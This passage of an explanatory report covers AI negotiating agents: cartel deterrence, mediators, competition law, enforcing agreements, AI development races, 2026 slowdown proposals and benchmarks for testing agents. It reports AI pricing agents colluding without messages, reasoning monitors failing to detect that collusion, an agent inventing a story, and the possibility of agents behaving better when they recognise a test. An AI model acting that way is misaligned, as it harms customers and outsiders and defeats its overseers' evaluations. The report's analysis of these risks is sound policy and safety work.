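When a harm is hidden, the charge must also be higher the less likely it is to be detected, as with the audit penalties described earlier. Each firm in the cartel gains $139 per period. If an investigator detects the cartel in one period out of ten and can fine it only for that period, the fine must exceed $1,390 per firm to deter it. The warden in the DeepSeek-R1 experiment typically took only a few per cent of profits, which may be why its fines had so little effect.

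### Limiting what agents can tell each other

A marketplace could ban private messages between competing sellers' agents. This would prevent open price-fixing like that in the vending simulations, without anyone having to identify each affected customer in advance. The marketplace could also limit the data that agents receive about their rivals. In experiments by Keppo and colleagues, unequal access to past prices reduced the price increase from 22 to 7 per cent.

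A complete ban on messages between agents would also prevent useful agreements. Some vending agents pooled their orders to meet a supplier's minimum, which Li and colleagues did not count as misaligned. Agents that share a fishery need to discuss catch limits. A better rule would allow messages only on a recorded channel that an independent auditor can read, and would restrict the subjects agents may discuss. The auditor would need access to confidential business information, and the firms would have to trust it not to leak any.

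The main weakness is that agents can collude without exchanging messages. The sellers that Fish and colleagues studied communicated only through their prices. A marketplace can't hide prices from competitors if customers need to see them, but it could stop supplying convenient records of every past price change.

### A mediator with duties to third parties

A mediator can suggest deals that the parties would not have found themselves, but its recommendations depend on whose gains it counts. In their experiment, Erdogan and colleagues told the mediator to maximise the parties' total gain. If A and B gave a mediator the same instructions for their sales, it would recommend the cartel, because their joint profit would rise from $2,222 to $2,500. A mediator that also counted customers' gains would reject the cartel, because the total gain would fall from $4,444 to $3,750.

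The mediator's instructions should therefore name the groups whose losses it must count and specify how to weigh those losses. If the mediator simply added up gains and losses, a large profit for the firms could outweigh serious harm to a few households. A and B could instead tell it to reject any proposal that leaves a household without heating, whatever the firms would gain.

The mediator also needs reliable information about people who are absent. Getting it usually means collecting data or consulting them, which takes time and money. If the firms choose and pay the mediator, it has a reason to please them, and if it refuses a profitable deal, they can make the deal without it. A mediator protects outsiders much better when the grid operator appoints it and won't connect the firms without its approval.

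### Competition law and certification

Competition law already covers open price-fixing. Li and colleagues explain that an agreement between competitors to coordinate prices can break US and EU law even if they never carry it out. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* argues that prosecutors could readily act if two firms' chatbots arranged a price rise by email. Using an AI agent is no excuse either. "'The model did it' is not compliance," said Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues.

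Tacit collusion is harder to deal with because it is largely legal. The usual justification for allowing it is that people struggle to sustain it without communicating. The pricing experiments weaken that argument, since some AI agents collude without communicating. A defender of the current rules can answer that firms have always watched their rivals' prices, and that simulated markets leave out changing costs, new competitors and other obstacles to collusion.

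A recent California law makes it easier to bring an antitrust claim without direct evidence of a conspiracy, and the US Justice Department's case against the software company RealPage targeted the sharing of information between competitors. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* proposes a stricter rule, under which a firm could let an agent set prices only after showing that the agent competes in tests that resemble the firm's market. The tests would have to stay off the public internet and change often, so that developers could not train models to pass them.

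Certification would cost firms money and might keep small sellers from using agents. It would also be unreliable if it covered only the model. Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend on the data an agent sees, how often it acts and which opponents it meets, so a certificate should cover the whole pricing system and lapse when the firm changes that system. The test would do well to include the forced price cuts used by Tran and Yu, but the examiner should also record how much customers pay, because sellers can keep prices high without punishing price cuts.

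Competition law does little to protect people who aren't customers. It would not stop A and B from causing outages, or help the contractor if B blocked the road. For the shared connection, the grid operator would do better to charge for outages and set a firm limit on winter power use before the agents start to bargain. The agents could then divide the remaining power without deciding how much risk the neighbours should bear.

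## Enforcing agreements and restraining races between principals

The grid operator can enforce a limit on winter power because it controls the connection. But many deals that A and B might make with each other have no such enforcer, including A's earlier offer to give back 20 MW next year in return for a larger share now. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists commitment problems among seven factors that can lead AI systems into miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

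### Making a promise binding

Suppose a megawatt is worth $60,000 a year to A, as in the earlier trade of a 10 MW block. If A has promised to hand back 20 MW for a year, it gains $1.2 million by keeping the power instead. Enforcing the promise means taking that gain away or making it impossible for A to keep the power.

B first needs to know whose promise it is accepting. A's agent should carry a signed credential that names A, expires on a set date, and states what the agent may agree to, such as trades of up to 20 MW for up to a year. The operator can keep a register where A can cancel the credential if someone steals it or the agent misbehaves. B's software should check the register before accepting anything.

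Technical standards cover part of this. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in April 2025, lets agents from different developers describe their abilities and exchange tasks. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from September 2025, adds signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy. These records help prove that an agent had authority, but they don't show whether the agent used it well.

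The law mostly accepts contracts made by software. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every US state has adopted, lets two parties' electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviewed it. A 2024 United Nations model law offers similar rules for countries to enact. It is less clear how far a principal must answer for statements it neither authorised nor expected. Unlike an ordinary ordering program, which does what its owner set it to do, a language model can make such statements. One of the agents in Anthropic's market, for example, invented a story about moving house.

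A and B can reduce that uncertainty in their own contract. They could agree that each firm bears the loss when its agent makes a mistake within the limits of its credential, and that a deal outside those limits binds nobody. A then has a reason to keep its agent's limits tight, and B has a reason to check them.

With *escrow*, a third party holds a deposit from A and pays it to B if A breaks the promise. If B can always prove a breach, a deposit of slightly more than $1.2 million removes A's gain from breaking the promise. If B can prove it only four times in five, the deposit must exceed $1.5 million. A cannot use the money while it is held, and a small firm may not have that much.

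Automatic execution needs no deposit. The operator could program the substation to lower A's maximum by 20 MW on the agreed date, which leaves A with no decision to make. But this works only for terms that software can measure. Software can't check, for example, whether A has kept a promise to support B's next planning application. The transfer would also go ahead if circumstances had changed, such as if B's site had burned down and the 20 MW would sit idle, so the contract should let the firms suspend the transfer by joint consent.

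For everything else, the firms need evidence and someone to judge it. Each agent can sign its messages, and the operator can store copies in a log that neither firm can alter. The log should also record which model and instructions each agent used, because otherwise it is hard to tell a faulty agent from a dishonest principal.

Repeated dealing can give a party reason to keep a promise even without a judge to enforce it. Suppose cooperation with B brings A $400,000 in each later year, and B would never deal with A again after a breach. If d is A's discount factor for one year, A does better to keep its promise when 400,000 × d/(1 − d) is more than the $1.2 million it would gain from a breach, so d must be above 0.75. This incentive fails when the relationship is about to end. It also fails if A can return under another name, so the credential must be traceable to a real firm.

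### Contracts and mediators

In the peak-hours game described earlier, each firm gains 3 if both limit their power use and 1 if neither does. If only one limits its use, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Programs that read each other's code can make cooperation an equilibrium, but a contract can do so without anyone reading code. Suppose a firm that breaks the limit alone must pay the other 2.5. It ends up with 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by complying. A firm that complies alone also ends up with 2.5, more than the 1 it would get by breaking the limit too. Complying is therefore the better choice whatever the other firm does.

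In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell let learning agents agree to binding transfers of reward that depended on how each agent behaved. They proved that when the agents can see everything in the game and have a rich enough set of contracts, every equilibrium of a standard type gives the highest total payoff. They also tested contracts in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource, where payment was automatic and no agent could hide a breach. The results therefore show what contracts can do once enforcement works.

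The mediators described earlier only proposed deals, but a mediator can also act for every party that opts in. In the peak-hours game, the firms could instruct it to limit both firms' power use if both opt in, and to limit neither's if only one does. A firm that opts in then gets 3 if the other also opts in, and otherwise does no worse than if it had stayed out and used full power. Both firms have to trust the mediator with their equipment, but they don't have to trust each other. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev trained a mediator alongside the agents it served, rewarding it for total welfare while giving the agents a reason to opt in. Their experiments used simple one-off and repeated games.

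Neither device determines the division. If A considers 57.1 MW fair, it has no reason to opt in to a mediator that always awards 50 MW. A mediator that serves only its members must also be bound by the duties to outsiders described in the previous section.

### When both principals choose tough agents

Even with perfect enforcement, each firm chooses what kind of agent to send. Suppose two measured agents settle on 50 MW each, and a tough agent gets 60 MW against a measured one. Two tough agents also split the connection evenly if they reach a deal, but their talks fail with probability f, and then neither firm gets anything. The table shows expected shares in MW, with A's first.

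| | B sends a measured agent | B sends a tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends a measured agent** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **A sends a tough agent** | 60, 40 | 50(1 − f), 50(1 − f) |

If B sends a measured agent, A gets 60 MW with a tough agent and 50 with a measured one. If B sends a tough agent, A expects 50(1 − f) MW with a tough agent and 40 with a measured one. A tough agent is therefore better for A whatever B does, as long as f is below 20 per cent. The firms are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If f is 10 per cent, for example, each firm's best choice is a tough agent, and each expects 45 MW, although both would have had 50 with measured agents.

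When f, the probability that two tough agents fail to agree, is above 20 per cent, the game becomes Chicken, because the best reply to a tough agent is a measured one. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm sends a tough agent with probability 0.2/f. If f is 50 per cent, each firm sends a tough agent 40 per cent of the time and expects 46 MW. If two tough agents always fail to agree, each firm expects 48 MW, as in the earlier race to lock in 60 MW.

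The firms therefore do worst when f is just under 20 per cent, where each expects little more than 40 MW. A fallback that cut f from 50 to 15 per cent would lead both firms to send tough agents, lowering each firm's expected share from 46 to 42.5 MW. The firms would gain only if the fallback cut f below 8 per cent.

These results assume that the firms know f. If both believe it is 10 per cent when it is really 40, both send tough agents and average only 30 MW each. Firms can estimate f by simulating talks between the agents they might use. They may also end up with tough agents without choosing them, since developers who reward an agent only for its own share tend to make it more aggressive.

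A penalty on toughness worth more than 10 MW would make a measured agent the better choice against either opponent. But the operator would have to recognise toughness, and an agent that holds out for 60 MW may have a good case. Charging both firms when talks fail is easier. If f is 10 per cent, a charge worth more than 50 MW makes a tough agent the worse choice against another tough one. But this only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a game of Chicken, because a tough agent still gets 60 MW against a measured one.

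A shared division rule, recommended earlier for firms with unequal agents, works better because it leaves less to win by being tough.

Disclosing an agent's policy can help or harm. If f is above 20 per cent and A can prove that its agent is tough, B does best to send a measured agent and A gets 60 MW, so each firm races to prove first that its own agent is tough. A conditional policy avoids this race. For example, A could bind itself to send a measured agent if B does, and a tough one otherwise. With f at 10 per cent, B would then get 50 MW by sending a measured agent and 45 MW by sending a tough one.

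Firms that bargain every year can reach the same result through retaliation. A firm that turns tough gains 10 MW once, but if both firms then stay tough, it loses 5 MW a year at the same f. Restraint is the better choice if the firm's yearly discount factor is above two-thirds. If f is only 1 per cent, the discount factor must be above 0.95, because retaliation then does little damage.

### The race to develop AI

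Companies and states that develop AI face a similar choice about safety. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI system. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
2. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down.
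3. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
4. A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works. The number e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, the chance that the system works times the advantage of having built it oneself. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the added risk is ε. The two effects balance when se/μ = 1/n, so

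s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. Safety is higher when μ is large, because skill then matters more than cutting corners. With μ = 2, the model gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
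| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous because it lets teams see when taking a risk would benefit them. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to stay in the race. When everyone's capability is public, the leader also cuts precautions if its closest rival is not far behind. But if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, extra teams can lower the risk because a weak team is then less likely to win.

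The model has a single winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once. Real developers release one system after another and can learn from accidents, so the model's percentages are not forecasts. The result about knowledge is also not evidence against inspections that enforce an agreement, because the teams in the model cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements, joint projects and shared technology as ways out of the race, and they note that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

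### Why developers might coordinate first

A race that ends safely may still leave several powerful AI systems that must bargain with each other. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges argues that developers should address this before their systems meet. Training usually rewards a system for reaching agreement with its training partners, so systems trained separately by different developers may learn incompatible standards. Torges compares this with human upbringing. In experiments where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, average offers from students at Western universities were usually 42 to 48 per cent. Across fifteen small-scale societies, average offers ranged from 25 to 57 per cent.

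Torges argues that if developers left this to more capable systems, the systems would have to bargain over a common standard, as A and B would over a division rule, and then over how to settle that dispute. Developers can agree more easily today because they know less. A developer can hardly predict whether Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's would favour its future system, so it has little to argue about. It can also see that a war between the systems would be terrible, which gives it a strong reason to agree.

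This argument supports bargaining standards more strongly than it supports limits on development. Developers know roughly who is ahead and who has more chips, so they can easily tell whom a slowdown would hurt.

Torges describes two options for developers. They could build separate but compatible systems by agreeing on features such as the training environment, the measure of joint welfare, or the guidelines for high-stakes bargaining. Such an agreement would largely enforce itself, because a developer that departed from it would make its own system more likely to clash with others. Or they could build one joint system, which would remove the bargaining between systems and end the race between its builders. Torges prefers the joint system on altruistic grounds, but thinks the work of merging two organisations would push developers towards compatible systems. He knows of no case in which parties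 merged their projects to solve this kind of coordination problem. States have collaborated on projects such as CERN and the International Space Station mainly to share costs and expertise.

The developers would still have to choose among possible agreements. If one is clearly ahead and chooses first, the others gain by adopting its standard. In a close race, each may fix its own standard before seeing what the others have done. If they release new versions repeatedly, each may hold out for the standard it prefers. Some developers may not notice the problem, and competition law may restrict what rivals can agree on.

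Torges suggests tournaments in which different developers' systems bargain with each other before release, which would reveal clashes while developers can still fix them. He also considers requiring each new system to pass tests against existing ones. But developers might then rush to release first so that others would have to adapt to their systems.

### What developers offered in 2026

Developers have so far talked more about the speed of the race than about how their systems will bargain. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each capability threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI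 wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text.

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and it cites the resulting competitive loss as a reason for common standards. It has also published its progress on perplexity, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Developers need a common measure to apply a common threshold. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, rivals take more risks when they know more about each other's progress, so publishing these figures is safer once the thresholds bind everyone.

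On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of its builders and the societies that govern it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks, to January 2027, and gives six researchers from the evaluation group METR access similar to an employee's. It also waits 14 days before using a new model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

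Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, which suggests that a developer will accept a much longer delay if its rivals must do the same. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also notes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

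Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that it relies entirely on the regulator and would let established developers write the rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the US congressman Greg Casar wants to ban AI that people cannot control, while Amodei considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable. The plan could also harm customers, because an agreement among rivals to delay their products looks much like an agreement to restrict output. A public body should therefore check that each delay serves safety.

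None of these voluntary steps binds a competitor. US legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). President Trump could still veto a bill.

### Agreements between states

A national law would not restrain developers abroad. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). After Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

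The two governments have left that understanding out of every written statement on the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi more broadly, as saying that the countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Without a text, nobody can say what would count as a breach. For example, a commander who approves a machine's recommendation within seconds has taken part in the decision but may not have checked the recommendation.

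The rivalry also continues. The US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced "joint guardrails" with China, but also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, as quoted in Frudd's *Bessent* (2026). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a government that believes this has high enmity, which gives it more reason to cut precautions.

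A much stricter proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would:

- ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
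- approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴;
- track new AI chips, locate existing ones, and ban clusters of more than 16 high-end H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites;
- restrict research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, others would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers admit that their plan would give up the American lead and some useful AI, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. Better training methods could also weaken the limits, since developers would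 need fewer operations to reach the same ability.

Public opinion may be less of an obstacle, at least in the United States. The post *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI is developing too fast.

### Could AI systems help to conclude such agreements?

AI negotiators could do much of the preparation by drafting alternative texts, looking for trades between issues such as chip sales and inspection rights, and simulating how the other side might respond. As with the grid connection, people should make the binding offers, especially since the models in Payne's simulated nuclear crises never made a concession.

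AI verifiers may be more useful. Inspectors could run one on a sealed computer at a data centre, where it would read the training records and report only whether each run stayed below the limit. It could then delete everything else, as in the secure box that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose for agents that inspect each other. Each country would learn whether the other was complying, but not how far its research had come. This would protect trade secrets and limit knowledge of rivals' progress, which makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

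Both governments would have to trust the verifier, and neither is likely to accept one the other has trained. They could build a simple one together, or each could supply its own and have people inspect whenever the two disagree. The verifier should be much weaker than the systems it checks, so that the agreement doesn't depend on a model it is meant to restrict. It should use chip counts and power meters as well as what a model writes, because in the pricing experiments described earlier, models that read an agent's reasoning failed to detect changes in how much it colluded.

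A verifier can check only the chips and records it can reach. Finding a hidden data centre still requires inspectors, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. If the verifier finds a breach, governments have to decide whether to impose sanctions, and they may hesitate if sanctions would hurt their own economies.

An AI system also cannot settle how the United States and China should share the losses from a slowdown. Equal limits on new training would preserve the American lead in existing models, while letting China catch up first would end it. An AI mediator could calculate what each side would lose under either plan, but the two governments would have to agree on how to weigh a lost lead against a lower risk of disaster. They could start with a rule that both can already verify and that affects them about equally, such as advance notice of very large training runs.

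## Testing a negotiating system before release

A principal needs to know how an agent behaves before relying on it, whether the agent trades evening power with a neighbour or helps two governments draft an agreement. The principal should test the whole system it plans to use, including the instructions, the working limits and the software that checks deals, because changing any of these can change the results.

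### What to measure

The most obvious measure of an agent, how many deals it closes, can be badly misleading. Suppose A tests three agents that try to buy a 10 MW block worth $600,000 to A. In six of ten simulated talks, the seller's cost is $400,000 and it opens by asking for $580,000. In the other four, the seller's cost is $700,000 and it asks for $750,000, so no price suits both sides.

The eager agent accepts every opening price, and the passive agent accepts any below $600,000. The bargaining agent gets the price down to $500,000 in five talks but loses the sixth possible deal by holding out too long.

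| | Eager | Passive | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks that end in a deal | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| Agreement where a deal is possible | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Refusal where none is possible | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Share of possible surplus realised by both sides | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Share of possible surplus claimed for A | 10% | 10% | 42% |
| Losing deals accepted | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A's total gain | −$480,000 | $120,000 | $500,000 |

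The eager agent has a 100% agreement rate but loses A almost half a million dollars. The passive agent never accepts a bad deal or misses a good one, yet it earns A less than a quarter of what the bargaining agent earns.

A test should also count the cost of delay. Liang and Xu found that their agents realised 95.4 per cent of the possible gains overall, but only 66.2 per cent once the researchers deducted the losses from slow talks. The figure for their equilibrium benchmark was 96.4 per cent.

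Tests should also measure the agent's conduct. Software can check its claims, as described earlier, and a second model can flag threats for a person to review. The simulation also needs outsiders who can be harmed, such as households that suffer a specified loss whenever both firms draw full power. The tester should report that loss separately, since a large profit would otherwise hide it. In some of the talks, the agent should be able to profit from lying, threatening or harming the households, because testers learn little from good conduct when the agent had nothing to gain by misbehaving.

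### TERMS-Bench

Zhang and colleagues built their May 2026 benchmark, TERMS-Bench, to separate some of these measures. When two language models negotiate, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from one model's weakness or the other's behaviour. TERMS-Bench therefore replaces the opponent with a program whose price limit, urgency and bargaining style are hidden from the model being tested but known to the tester. GPT-5.2 puts the program's moves into words but cannot change them.

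The agent negotiates a single price in three scenarios. A deal is possible in two of them, and in one of those two the opponent is in more of a hurry than usual. In the third, no deal is possible. Of the six kinds of opponent, four differ in how strongly they react to the agent's moves and whether their messages reveal their attitude, one sets erratic prices, and one applies pressure. Each model had 100 talks for each combination of scenario and opponent, or 1,800 in total, split evenly between buying and selling and between opening and responding.

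The table gives the results for all 13 models and for a simple rule that concedes 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer. Serious violations include prices outside the permitted range, terms worse than the agent's own limit, and invalid moves.

| Agent | Surplus claimed | Agreement where possible | Talks with a serious violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 99.3% | 0% |
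| GLM-5.1 | 68.6% | 95.1% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% | 98.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.0% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.9% | 99.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.8% | 97.5% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.6% | 99.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 60.4% | 98.2% | 2.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 60.1% | 99.1% | 1.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 59.7% | 97.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 99.4% | 0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 52.2% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
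| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9% | 52.2% | 0% |
| Simple rule | 38.7% | 99.9% | 0% |

Doubao closed more of the possible deals than any other model, but it claimed less of the surplus than all of them except GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and did worse than the simple rule. GLM-5.1 came second on surplus but sometimes broke the rules. Only Qwen3.6-Plus made deals where none was possible, in 0.17 per cent of those talks.

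To find the causes of weak results, the researchers also gave some agents the best available estimate of the opponent's hidden traits and told others the traits outright. GPT-4o-mini barely improved even when told the traits, so a principal using it would gain little from better information about the opponent. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from the estimate, but when told the actual traits, it bargained about as well as the researchers' calculated best strategy.

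Every model claimed 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less when its opponent's messages reflected the opponent's real attitude than when they revealed little. Friendly messages led agents to concede too much. Testers could check for this by running the same negotiations with and without conversation.

The ranking of the eleven retested models stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.90) when the researchers used a more realistic setting, with price histories for 831 Amazon products. In a simulated trading business with 192 possible deals, Claude Opus 4.6 earned $68,592, while the best simple rule earned $48,776. When the researchers linked deals into a longer business with running costs, GPT-4o-mini went bankrupt in half its runs and Grok 4.20 in one of four runs.

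The benchmark's opponent is a tightly controlled program that cannot change its whole approach after studying the agent, whereas a real opponent might. The benchmark also covers only price, and its main scores leave out false statements, threats and harm to outsiders.

### Copies, strangers and hostile opponents

The easiest way to test a language model's negotiating is to have it bargain with a copy of itself. But the two copies may agree because they share an arbitrary convention that another system may not follow.

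*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which both players want the same thing. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns them 10 together, and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can signal with a light without reducing their reward, but they have not agreed on what the light means. She can also give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, which leaves them with a safe 5. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

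Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, so it did well with copies of itself. In one game with GPT-5.2, Gemini's reasoning described the choice as arbitrary but treated "on" as the usual signal for cat. GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. The instructions told every agent to aim for good results with unfamiliar partners, but a test with copies would have given Gemini nearly full marks and missed the problem.

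Stronger models were not reliably better at this. Qwen3-14B usually took the safe option, while the far larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall much less often than the older GPT-5.2. Giving all the agents the same short text of general coordination principles did help, and they then consistently chose the safe 5. A grid operator could publish such a text for every agent on its network, though it would not settle a dispute over shares.

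Agents don't always do worse with other models than with copies of themselves. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues described earlier, mixed pairs did better than pairs of copies when their goals conflicted most. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested models on Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and found that teams combining a stronger and a weaker model scored between the two models' own results. This evidence is preliminary, but it means that A has to test its agent against other models instead of subtracting a fixed amount from the agent's score against copies.

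Such tests should balance the roles. In *PieArena* (2026), each model plays both roles in every scenario against each opponent, and speaks first in half the runs. If the talks fail, each side scores the value of its fallback. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) adds competition on the same side by having language models compete with conventional programs for the same customers. This matters for A if B could sell its spare power to someone else.

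A should also recruit experienced people to play B, since they may try tactics that no model would. Some opponents should be hostile, for example by inventing a deadline, asking for A's budget or making a threat that would not hurt A. Others should be erratic and contradict themselves, withdraw offers or stop replying. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a specially trained 30-billion-parameter agent kept winning good terms from hostile opponents, while general-purpose reasoning models often collapsed. The developers were testing their own agent, but the result suggests that tests with polite opponents can miss large differences between agents.

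If A uses a surrogate goal or a safe Pareto improvement, the same tests should check for the side effects and reasoning errors described earlier.

### The Concordia contest

The largest public test of cooperation with unfamiliar agents took place at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how 25 teams submitted agents for five simulated settings. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to join a strike, negotiated an alliance between two villages, and played games such as Chicken on a reality show.

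All the agents used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, so the teams competed only on the code around it. The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used scenarios and partners they had not seen. In "resident" scenarios, most of the participants ran the submitted agent, while in "visitor" scenarios it was in the minority and had to adapt to the others.

The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best). Only five agents clearly beat the baseline agent. Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, which suggests the teams had tuned the agents too closely to those cases.

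The ranking also depended on the opponents. The agent that came first in the main evaluation finished last, below the baseline, when six agents played each other in the final, and the agent that had come fourth won. Gemma 2 9B is now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence about current models, but a principal that picks the winner of a single tournament could still end up with an agent that does badly against other opponents.

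Tournaments can also reward spite, because an entrant can rise in the ranking by making its opponents do worse, even at some loss to itself. Caspar Oesterheld points this out in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, published in mid-2026, and proposes splitting the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only within its own. This gives each agent fewer opponents, so the results are less precise. A firm choosing among several agents can more simply compare how much each one earns and ignore whether it beat its opponent.

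One later project, the GLEE Competition, was held online in August 2026 and let agents bargain, negotiate and persuade in live games against other agents and people. Another, CoopEval, introduced in Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, compares mechanisms meant to help agents cooperate. CoopEval would be more useful to a grid operator, which can choose the rules but not the agents.

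### More parties and longer periods

A deal that looks good when the talks end may turn out badly later. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) follows six simulated countries for 20 quarters as they negotiate tariffs and shares of each other's trade once a year. Software rejects terms that are unclear or impossible, then works out how much each exporter can deliver. The final score, out of 100, combines growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and the supply of critical goods.

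Agents that received only a prompt to reason step by step reached agreement 75 per cent of the time but had a final score of 57.1. An agent designed to learn from the results of earlier deals scored 68.8. The simulated economy does not forecast a real one, but the failures are realistic. For example, A and B could agree on "evening power" without defining the hours, or B could promise 10 MW that it has already sold.

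*TradeWar* also shows how a deal between two parties can affect others. If a country promises one supplier 30 per cent of its imports of some product, the other suppliers must share the remaining 70 per cent, even if they took no part in the talks. If the favoured supplier previously had 20 per cent, the others lose one-eighth of their sales.

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), five agents negotiate repeatedly, and one of them secretly wants the talks to fail. The other four always have at least one deal that would suit them all. Models that did not reason before answering often accepted deals below their own minimum, so their agreement rates overstated how well they negotiated.

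Scores from different benchmarks are hard to compare. Albayaydh and Zhao cite an attempt to reproduce an older multi-party benchmark, which showed that results can depend on the model and the software around it. A developer should therefore use public scores to draw up a shortlist, then run tests on its own case.

### What simulated tests cannot show

Because nobody stands to lose a data centre in a simulation, people playing B for an afternoon may give up sooner than a firm whose survival depends on the power. A program playing B will try only the tactics its designer thought of.

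The agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Simulated talks tend to have tidy numbers and invented names, such as Fruitville, the town where Concordia's haggling took place. A model that noticed this might be more honest than it would be with real money at stake. A can make the tests harder to recognise by basing them on records of real talks, then compare the agent's conduct in them with its conduct in small real trades. A clear difference would mean the tests are a poor guide. Finding no difference would be reassuring, but it would not prove much about how the agent would behave in a much larger deal.

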